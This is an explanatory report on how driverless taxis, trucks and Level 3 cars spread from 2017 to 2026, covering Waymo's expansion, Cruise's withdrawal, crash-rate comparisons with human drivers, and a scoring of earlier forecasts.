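Leonard and colleagues wrote in July 2020, when Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, 5% to 10% of them without a safety driver. They expected fully automated driving to stay within limited regions and climates until at least 2030, and to take longer to reach rural areas and places with hard winters. It would spread region by region and in particular kinds of transport. They pictured taxis serving mapped corridors, such as the route between a city centre and its airport, while human drivers handled other trips and bad weather. They did not say how many cities would count as "widespread" deployment, so people could disagree about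 whether the forecast came true.

In Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* (2021), Shladover now expected freight to come before passengers, with limited automated trucking on quiet rural highways and small delivery vehicles in towns during the 2020s. He thought ride-hailing might become available on a limited basis, but that nationwide deployment would take decades at the pace companies were then going. He also thought Tesla's method, which relied on cameras and built up from driver assistance, appeared to rule out safe and reliable driving without supervision.

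Shladover's argument for trucks rests on the domain explanation. Demand for taxis is greatest in dense city centres, which are the hardest places to drive, while a truck on a long motorway meets simpler traffic. A delivery vehicle with nobody inside can also drive very cautiously without annoying passengers. He gave less weight to how much a company could earn in city centres.

In March 2025 Brooks added a prediction for the ten years to 1 January 2036 (Brooks 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). He predicts that two American companies, Waymo first and Amazon's Zoox second, will determine whether self-driving cars succeed or the United States abandons them. He expects the outcome to depend on how often people have to intervene, because that will determine whether the services make a profit. The other forecasters mostly disagreed about when driverless cars would spread, while Brooks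 left open the possibility that they would not.

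## How driverless service spread on public roads, 2017 to 2026

In November 2017 Waymo began running minivans with nobody in the driver's seat on public streets in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Waymo chose a place where driving was already easy, with wide, well-marked roads, little rain and no snow. It mapped the streets and kept the vans inside a geofence, but built nothing there. Until October 2020 almost everyone who rode without a safety driver was an employee or a tester under a confidentiality agreement.

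### Waymo, from one suburb to 14 cities

Since then Waymo has widened most of the conditions in its operational design domain (ODD), usually one or two at a time.

| Date | Change | What widened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Anyone may ride in about 50 square miles of suburban Phoenix | Riders |
| 2022 | Driverless cars in San Francisco | Place, traffic density, hills, fog |
| 2023–2025 | Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta | Place |
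| November 2025 | Public rides on freeways around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco | Road type, speed |
| February 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, making 10 metropolitan areas | Place |
| Spring 2026 | More than 1,400 square miles in 11 cities | Place |
| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego and Tampa, making 14 cities | Place, and soon snow |
| October 2026 | San Antonio's airport, and nearly 250 square miles more in five areas | Place |

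Driverless service still starts in a small part of each new city. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) put the Texas launch zones at 25 to 60 square miles, about the size of the first Phoenix area. But the stages of a launch have become much shorter. In Phoenix, almost three years passed between the first van without a driver and the public opening. On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced that its employees would soon ride without a human specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported on 2 September that the company was admitting public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. San Diego and Tampa opened to anyone with the app on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

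In each city, Waymo usually admits employees first, then people from an interest list, then the general public. In Houston, the step from the list to the public took six months, during which more than 100,000 people rode. Limiting rides to a list doesn't make streets easier to drive on, so this stage probably has more to do with the number of cars and support staff. Waymo admits teenagers last. In September 2026 it let 13- to 17-year-olds in Nashville ride alone on accounts linked to a parent's, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis* lists six more cities that followed in December.

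In July 2020 Waymo gave at most about 200 driverless rides a week. By February 2026 it gave more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles more than five years after the Chandler vans started running. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, its driverless total rose from 170.7 million miles to 271.3 million, an average of at least a million miles every two days.

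The law has held Waymo back in some places but not in most. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the driving and the Public Utilities Commission must approve carrying passengers. On 14 August 2026 the commission approved service in the rest of the Bay Area, in Sacramento and from Los Angeles to the Mexican border (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The DMV had approved the same areas the year before. Waymo said it would expand gradually, so its permitted area is now much larger than its service area. New York still requires a person at the wheel, and in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow limited driverless services outside New York City.

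Waymo has to negotiate access to airports separately, because the airport's operator controls the kerb. It won access to Phoenix's airport first, then San José's and San Francisco's. In its latest ordinary expansion, Waymo added parts of Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The added area is about five times what Waymo first opened in Phoenix.

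Other American companies are well behind. Amazon's Zoox began offering free public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025, but only between a few fixed destinations. In December 2026, Hyundai-backed Motional removed the safety drivers from the taxis it runs there with Uber.

### Adding freeways and snow

Waymo's employees began riding driverless on Phoenix freeways in January 2024, and California approved freeway driving at up to 65 mph that March. Waymo didn't open freeway rides to the public until November 2025, 20 months after the approval, so in California the timing depended on the company's own readiness. Freeways have fewer kinds of road user than city streets, but a car in trouble can't simply stop in its lane. Some of the work also has to be repeated in each place. In August 2026, six months after opening in Dallas, Waymo was still preparing to test driverless cars on that city's freeways.

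Snow is harder because it affects the sensors, the map and the tyres at once. Flakes scatter the laser pulses that measure distance, drifts cover lane markings and kerbs, and the road loses most of its grip. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road stops in about 14 metres. On packed snow it might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 48 metres. To stop within 14 metres on that snow, it would have to be travelling at about 27 km/h.

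Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes the company's newest sensor set, which has heaters and an automatic cleaning system to keep cameras and lidar clear without the car having to pull over. The software classifies the surface ahead as snow, slush, ice or ordinary road. When it detects low grip, it reduces speed and accelerates and brakes more gently. Each car also shares its measurements with the rest of the city's fleet, so a car that detects ice on a bridge can warn the others.

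To test winter driving, Waymo drove tens of thousands of miles in snowy parts of upstate New York, Michigan and the Sierra Nevada, made cars lose traction on ice at closed courses, and simulated rare events such as the snowstorm that hit New Orleans in January 2025. The road miles are useful for training but far too few to establish a crash rate, since human drivers in Waymo's cities have a police-reported crash only about once every 250,000 miles. The case for driving in snow therefore rests mainly on the closed courses and the simulator.

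Waymo handled most of the approval internally. Its safety framework sets the criteria for release, and the company writes rules for each city on the conditions in which its cars may run. Colorado law has allowed driverless cars since 2017 if they can obey the traffic laws, and sets no separate test for snow. Denver's service opened to the public in September, so its first winter of public service will be 2026–27. The rules on when to operate matter as much as the software, because a fleet that parked during every storm would have a good safety record but a narrower ODD than its map suggests.

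### Cruise's withdrawal and Waymo's recalls

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber sold the programme in 2020. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), lists the crash as one of two that were enough to damage public confidence and end development programmes.

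The other involved Cruise, which General Motors owned. Cruise had expanded both the hours and the streets in its San Francisco domain. Its first permit for paid driverless rides, in June 2022, allowed 30 cars on selected streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the state let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour.

Cruise operated under the wider permit for less than three months. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her too. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so it pulled over to the kerb as designed, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a sound way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here doing so safely depended on detecting the person under the car.

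California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise had not made clear to officials that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension and recalled 950 of them. General Motors stopped funding the robot taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

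Waymo has issued recalls but has not withdrawn its service. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update reported to the federal safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The filings roughly indicate the fleet's size at the time.

| Filing | Cars | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck while another vehicle was towing it at an odd angle |
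| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at low speed |
| December 2025 | More than 3,000 | Cars passed school buses that had stopped for children |

The pickup truck was a rare situation, but driverless cars have also made mistakes around school buses, which stop every school day. Austin's school district counted about 20 violations by Waymo cars around stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025, some of them after Waymo had changed the software. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. According to Waymo, the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child.

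### What the taxis still need from maps and people

Before opening a new area, Waymo sends cars with human drivers to scan the streets and record lanes, kerbs, signals and crossings. Unlike Google's early test cars, today's taxis can handle a street that differs from the map, for example because of roadworks, and pass the change on to the other cars. But the map still matters to safety. The alley where a Waymo car hit the pole in 2024 had no kerb, and the map did not mark the edge of the roadway. Waymo responded by updating its software and correcting the map.

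Leonard and colleagues warned in 2020 that such maps were costly to make and keep up to date. They may still be, but Waymo was able to add nearly 250 square miles in a week.

Remote assistance also now takes fewer people per car. In November 2023 Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the company had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that each car needed help 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Neither figure includes mechanics, cleaners and roadside crews.

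A staffing ratio like this works only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent an assistant a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

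In a hypothetical example, suppose 70 assistants each take one minute to answer a request, so together they can handle 70 a minute. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, only 50 arrive each minute. If a blackout makes 1,000 of the cars send a request every five minutes, those cars alone send 200 a minute, and the queue grows by at least 130 every minute. Aviation engineers face the same problem when one cause disables several backup systems. The stopped cars had arguably reached a minimal risk condition, which is safe enough for one car on a quiet street, but dozens of cars stopped at junctions can delay a fire engine. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would request help less often.

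### How the crashes compare with those of human drivers

The most recent figures come from Waymo, which compares its 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 with human driving in the same areas. It counts 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about 3, where human drivers would have had 58). It also counts 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

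Waymo has an interest in the result, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises an independent study by Teoh and colleagues, which covers about 50 million driverless miles in 2021–2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The table compares the two sources.

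| City | Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Difference in police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | +4% |
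| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | Not studied |

Waymo's injury rate barely changes from city to city, while the rate for human drivers varies more than threefold. Waymo's cars had only slightly more injuries per mile on San Francisco's crowded streets than in the suburbs and on the wide roads of Phoenix. This is better than Jang's warning about moving software from Phoenix to San Francisco would suggest, although Waymo had years to adapt the software in between.

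The two sources disagree most about Austin, where the IIHS result rested on only about 555,000 miles, as Collision Repair Mag notes, so one crash more or less would have changed it a great deal. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes after 21 million miles there. The gap for San Francisco is smaller but harder to attribute to chance. The sources count different kinds of crash over different years, but their different human benchmarks probably also contribute to the gap. Teoh and colleagues took theirs from the whole urbanised area, far beyond the city centre. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its taxis drive most, and people crash more in those districts, so the IIHS method probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

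The types of crash are more informative than the totals.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are now rear-end collisions, and other people cause most of these. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which covers every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, found a similar pattern. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the numbers are equal. Cautious driving can't stop an inattentive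 driver from hitting the car from behind, and abrupt braking might make such crashes more likely.

Insurance claims offer another check, because they depend on liability, not on whether anyone called the police. Jang cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, which have more safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

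None of these comparisons is exact. The main difficulties are these:

- **Unreported crashes.** American drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report all of its own. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this, using a national estimate that may not fit each city.
- **Judgement.** Teoh and colleagues read the reports and decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. If they had missed half of Waymo's, its rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human one.
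- **Empty cars.** About half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* attributes 42% of the apparent difference in how often a serious crash hurts someone to this.
- **Easier conditions.** The human benchmarks leave out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% for human drivers. Slow streets tend to produce milder crashes.
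- **Time of day.** People crash more at night, and the available mileage data do not allow a correction for it.

Correcting these flaws would change the size of Waymo's advantage but is unlikely to erase a gap this wide. The results apply only to Waymo, because no other American company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate. The federal files can also mislead anyone comparing companies, because Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for only "none" therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is an unreliable sign of severity, since a company may tow a barely damaged taxi because its sensors no longer work.

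### Robot taxis in China

Baidu, the Chinese search company, started smaller than Waymo and expanded faster. In August 2022 it won permits to charge for rides in Wuhan and Chongqing with nobody but the passengers in the car. The Wuhan service began with five cars running from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. in an area of 13 square kilometres. By 2024 it ran around the clock, and Baidu said it covered more than 3,000 square kilometres. By the end of October 2025, Baidu's service, Apollo Go, was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week across all its cities.

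Chinese cities have done more than American ones to equip their roads for driverless cars. Beijing set up a test zone in its Yizhuang district in 2020 and fitted junctions there with cameras and radar that send information to passing cars. This is a mild form of environmental control that leaves the street open to the public. Nobody has shown how much the equipment helps, and Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide all build cars that can drive without it.

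In November 2025, WeRide and Uber opened a driverless service in Abu Dhabi, the first outside the United States and China. The growth of Chinese companies is evidence that their services work commercially and technically, but it provides little evidence of how safe they are relative to human drivers, because the companies don't publish crash reports comparable with American ones.

### Freight trucks on fixed routes

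A truck on a motorway follows a more restricted route than a taxi but takes longer to stop. Aurora, an American company, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025, by day and in good weather. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora said this person was an observer and would not drive. Under the definition used for taxis, a truck with someone at the controls who could take over is not clearly driverless, even if the company tells that person not to drive.

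Aurora widened its ODD piecemeal, as Waymo did, adding night driving in July 2025 and a route from Fort Worth to El Paso that autumn. By January 2026 it had covered about 250,000 miles without anyone driving, roughly as far as Waymo was travelling every half day.

Rules written for human drivers also hindered driverless trucks. A truck driver who stops on an American highway must set out warning triangles within ten minutes, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. The federal trucking regulator refused Aurora's request to use flashing lights on the cab instead, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

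Kodiak, another American truck developer, began with the easier domain of private roads, where it has run driverless trucks for an oilfield supplier in the Permian Basin of Texas since the end of 2024. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI reported that the company rated itself 99% ready for driverless runs on the highway between Dallas and Houston, but would not begin them until its safety case was complete.

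### Level 3 cars

In 2021 Honda leased out 100 Level 3 cars in Japan that could drive themselves in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h. Mercedes followed in Germany in 2022 with a system that worked at up to 60 km/h, and raised the limit to 95 km/h in 2025. The Mercedes system worked only on motorways, in daylight and without heavy rain, and at the higher speed it needed another car ahead to follow. In January 2026 Mercedes dropped it from the revised S-Class because few buyers wanted it and it was expensive to provide.

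In December 2025 China approved its first two Level 3 models, one for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for expressways in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. In July 2026 IIHS still described vehicles with such systems as "very rare". Shladover doubted in 2016 that Level 3 would appear outside traffic jams, which was slightly too pessimistic, but the commercial result has been close to what he expected.

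### Tesla, from everywhere to inside a geofence

Tesla took the "something everywhere" route furthest. Its customers can use its driver assistance on most roads in North America, but they must supervise it. When Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, however, it adopted most of Waymo's restrictions. The service ran inside a geofence, closed at midnight, stopped in bad weather and admitted only invited riders. It wasn't driverless, because an employee sat in the front passenger seat, ready to stop the car.

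Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla had begun rides without staff monitors, but most of the fleet kept them much longer. IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) reported in August that the Austin cars appeared to be running without staff, based on data from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that monitors the fleet. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, also described this only as a possibility.

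Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles by 22 July 2026, according to company figures reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). The total had passed one million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). The fleet therefore averaged about 14,000 miles a day between those dates, far below Waymo's average of more than 550,000 a day in the first half of the year.

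Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 miles is weak evidence of safety. At the human crash rate that IIHS calculated, drivers would average 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance and would have none about 21% of the time. Tesla also did not define "notable".

Tesla uses geofences too, although it had said its cars would work anywhere because they don't depend on detailed laser-scanned maps like the ones Waymo makes. Lambert put the Houston geofence at about 250 square miles in October 2026, although the size of a geofence doesn't show how many cars inside it run without staff. The need for maps therefore can't be the only reason robotaxis are kept within a boundary. Tesla still has to establish that its software is reliable enough in each place without a person to correct it.

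In September 2026 Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, on public roads in Austin. Musk told shareholders in December that Cybercabs get stuck and that staff then drive them remotely. SAE classes this as remote driving, not remote assistance, but a car that has already stopped safely by itself can still count as Level 4. Tesla also sells the Cybercab to private owners for $30,000. Musk said sales were slow because it has no manual controls, which leaves owners no way to drive it where its software does not operate.

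## Whether the restricted settings predict the path for cars

Metros, mines and ports lost their drivers before cars did, and Waymo's taxis have since spread from one suburb to 14 cities. The staged path therefore looks confirmed, but a prediction can come true for reasons other than the ones behind it. Inferring the path for cars from the restricted settings takes five claims:

1. Restriction explains why metros, mines and ports became driverless early.
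2. Operators can divide public roads into domains that are restricted in the relevant way.
3. Competence gained in one domain carries over to the next.
4. Each widening earns back its cost.
5. The widening continues until cars can drive almost anywhere.

The early cases support the claim about restriction only in a modified form, which is that driverless machines came first where one organisation could make the task easy and would keep the savings. Nobody has that control over a public street, but a taxi company meets part of the condition. It keeps what it would have paid drivers, and it can choose its streets even if it can't alter them. A private motorist saves no wages and wants to drive everywhere. The early cases are therefore much better evidence about taxi fleets than about private cars. Level 3 cars are still very rare, which is consistent with this.

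### Streets that anyone may enter

A geofence limits where a driverless taxi can go but doesn't stop other people from entering the area, so a sceptic in 2017 could reasonably have said that automation in sealed tunnels was no guide to automation on open streets.

Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do over the same distance, which counters the sceptic's safety objection. This supports the prediction about cars but weakens the analogy with metros, because metros succeeded when builders removed the difficult situations, whereas Waymo's software learned to handle most of them.

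Choosing easy places still helped Waymo. Texas A&M professor Srikanth Saripalli said in the San Antonio Observer's *Waymo Launches Freeway Robotaxi Rides For First Time* that the company's record is strongest in warm cities with grid-patterned streets. San Francisco, with its hills and fog, is a partial exception, but Denver's first winter of public service will be a better test.

### What carries over to the next city

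A driving model can perform much worse in a city where it was not trained. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which SparseDrive, a research model, was trained only on recordings from Boston and then tested in three districts of Singapore.

| Test area | Average distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's | Share of planned paths that led to a collision |
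|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The collision rate rose between tenfold and fiftyfold. Letting the model adjust itself during the test recovered 8% to 45% of the loss.

This is a harsh test, because people drive on the left in Singapore and the training dataset was small by commercial standards. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result in the opposite direction. It adapted a model from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh without recordings of local drivers, using the same reward function and settings for both cities. The adapted versions did much better than the original.

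The commercial evidence is stronger than either experiment, because Waymo's injury rate is nearly the same in all five cities for which it publishes figures. But Waymo prepares its software for each city before it removes the safety drivers, so these rates don't show how well its cars would do in a city they hadn't been prepared for.

Rare events are a separate worry because a fleet encounters them more often as it drives more miles. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles had about a 10% chance of appearing during Waymo's first million driverless miles. At more than 550,000 miles a day, the fleet now encounters it roughly every 18 days. New places also bring their own hazards. In May 2026 Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some cars had driven into flooded areas. It had issued a recall over flooding only two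 weeks earlier (SFist, 2026).

More incidents don't mean more risk per mile. A growing fleet also encounters rare problems sooner, and Waymo can send a correction to every car at once. This reply depends on the corrections working. The flood recall evidently hadn't solved the problem by the time of the suspension, and another round of fixes later failed in freeway construction zones.

### Whether each new city pays for itself

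Every new city needs maps, depots, support staff and often permission. In California, the DMV approved Waymo's wider operating domain on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's filing, but the Public Utilities Commission did not approve the passenger safety plan for it until almost nine months later (CPUC, 2026).

How often a company pays this cost depends on the country. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) contrasts China, where cities issue the permits, with Britain, whose Automated Vehicles Act 2024 set up a national system. City permits haven't prevented fast growth in China, so they are probably a smaller obstacle than they seem.

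Waymo's launches have become much quicker since Phoenix, which suggests that the cost per city is falling too. The faster launches aren't proof, because investors can pay for expansion at a loss and Waymo doesn't publish its costs by city.

Demand may set a firmer limit. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) models an operator that chooses its streets, fleet hours and passenger routes together, within limits on service quality and risk, and tests the method on Manhattan. An operator planning this way can leave out a street that its cars could drive because the trips there don't justify the expense.

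Thin demand is especially costly because idle cars must be close enough to riders to keep waits short. If idle cars are scattered at random with d cars per square mile, the average distance to the nearest one is 1/(2√d) miles, so halving the distance takes four times as many cars. A town with a tenth of a city's demand per square mile needs as many idle cars per square mile to offer the same wait, but has a tenth of the fares to cover their cost.

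Tesla's service area in Houston has outgrown its fleet. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, counted 34 cars there, about one for every seven square miles. The app quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip, and the map included downtown spots that Tesla doesn't serve, according to *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'* (Lambert, 2026).

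The claim that operating areas will keep widening until cars can drive themselves anywhere is therefore the weakest of the five. Taxi companies could stop at the edges of large cities even if their software could go further. Private buyers might use driverless cars beyond those edges, since an owner doesn't depend on fares from neighbours, but sales of Tesla's Cybercab have been slow.

### The forecasts against the record

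The table scores the forecasts described earlier against events up to December 2026. A "not before" forecast counts as right if the event had not happened by the forecast date.

| Forecast | Record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened to the public in October 2020 | Wrong by about three years |
| Musk, 2015: Tesla drivers will soon be able to sleep on the way | Customers using its driver assistance must still supervise | Wrong |
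| Ghosn: automated cars on the road by 2020 | Depends on the meaning of "automated" | Too vague |
| Ford, 2016: taxis without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford opened no such service | Wrong |
| International Transport Forum, 2015: motorways may suit ordinary cars first, and cities may suit shuttles and taxis | Taxis did start in cities; driverless motorway systems for ordinary cars did not spread | Half right |
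| Templeton, 2016: Level 2 will be a footnote | Tesla drivers alone had covered 3 billion supervised miles by 2020 | Wrong so far |
| Shladover, 2016: self-parking garages within ten years | Germany approved one system, at Stuttgart airport, in 2022 | Mostly wrong |
| Shladover, 2016: driverless shuttles in pedestrian zones and campuses | A few routes, many with an attendant | Partly right |
| Shladover, 2016: automated buses and trucks on separate lanes | Driverless trucks went to ordinary highways instead | Mostly wrong |
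| Shladover, 2016: motorway systems for private cars will be the most widespread | Even Level 3 cars are very rare | Wrong |
| Shladover, 2016: no drive-anywhere car until about 2075 | None yet | Open |
| Leonard and colleagues, 2020: limited regions and climates until at least 2030 | 14 mostly warm cities | Right so far |
| Leonard and colleagues, 2020: taxis on mapped corridors | Taxis cover whole districts | Wrong |
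| Shladover, 2021: freight before passengers | Taxis are far ahead of trucks | Wrong |
| Shladover, 2021: Tesla's method appears to rule out safe unsupervised driving | Over a million unsupervised miles, too few to show safety | In doubt |
| Brooks: motorway lanes only for self-driving cars, not before 2021 | None in the United States | Right |
| Brooks: the same, with closer and faster driving, not before 2024 | None | Right |
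| Brooks: limited taxi service in a major US city, not before 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs three months earlier | Right unless suburbs count |
| Brooks: 10 major US cities, not before 2025 | February 2026 | Right |
| Brooks: 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, not before 2028 | 14 cities | Open |
| Brooks: driverless package delivery, not before 2023 | The start-up Nuro delivered pizza in part of Houston in 2021 | Arguably wrong |
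| Brooks: profitable self-parking garage, not before 2023 | No known example | Right |
| Brooks: taxi that stops anywhere in its area, not before 2032 | Waymo comes close, with remote assistance | Wrong if remote assistance is allowed |
| Brooks: every street of Greenwich Village and Cambridgeport, not before 2035 | New York still requires a person at the wheel | Open |
| Brooks: a major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area, 2027–2031 | None yet | Open |
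| Brooks: most US downtowns do so, not before 2045 | None yet | Open |
| Brooks, 2025: Waymo and Zoox will decide the industry's fate by 2036 | Waymo leads; Tesla has reached eight cities | Open |

Brooks's "not before" forecasts were safer than forecasts that something would happen by a given date. People who made "by" forecasts did badly, including those with no product to sell.

Shladover's wrong predictions from 2016 have a common cause. The garages, campus zones and separate lanes he named in Scientific American are the road settings most like a metro or a mine. He was right that driverless cars would need limits, and his restrictions on weather and mapped roads describe Waymo's early service quite well. But hardly anybody built the separate places, because of the same cost and ownership problems that had stopped automated highways. The domain explanation predicted the wrong locations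 when applied directly to roads, since driverless taxis went to open streets, where the customers were.

### Why city streets came before freeways

Shladover had good reasons for his forecast about freeways. Freeway traffic is simpler than city traffic, and Google's cars could already drive on freeways under supervision by 2013, according to Lee's *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (2025). Yet Waymo's public service ran on streets for five years before it used a freeway.

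Waymo mastered streets before freeways partly because taxi passengers get in and out on ordinary streets. A taxi that can drive only on streets is slow but still usable, whereas one that can drive only on freeways is useless, so Waymo would have had to master streets first even if freeways were easier. Trucks depend less on streets because a depot can stand beside the highway, and Aurora did start with a highway route.

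This explains the order but not the five-year gap, which Waymo had strong reasons to close. Lee describes a 21-mile race across Phoenix in 2023 in which a Tesla took the freeway and arrived in 26 minutes, while a Waymo car on surface streets took nearly 55. Waymo probably wouldn't have accepted that handicap for years unless it still needed the restriction.

Crash severity explains some of the delay. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. With half a second to react and firm braking, it needs about 75 metres to stop at 65 mph, compared with 15 at 25 mph. Mykel Kochenderfer, who directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, said in IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* that errors can have greater consequences on freeways and that an early accident could delay deployment.

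Human drivers are also a harder benchmark to match on freeways. In the 1990s, the fatal crash rate per mile on urban Interstates was about a third of the US average. If that ratio still holds, a company needs three times as many miles to show that it matches human drivers there, or roughly 800 million fatality-free miles instead of RAND's 275 million. Waymo's published safety comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how its cars compare with human drivers on freeways.

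The other candidate is the difficulty of stopping. The Forum pointed out in 2015 that a minimal risk condition may be harder to reach on an urban expressway than in a low-speed car park. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. Other drivers' mistakes caused most of them. In nearly all the crashes to which Waymo may have contributed, its car had been too cautious or had stopped in a bad place.

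One of those crashes happened in October 2025, when a routing error sent a car that Waymo had not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp with no shoulder. Four vehicles went around it safely, but after more than two minutes an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck reported back pain. The same stop on a city street would probably have caused only a short queue.

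Other incidents fit the pattern. In March 2026 a passenger in Miami reported that a Waymo car had reached the edge of its geofence and blocked a freeway on-ramp for 45 minutes. In April, Baidu's taxis stopped across Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

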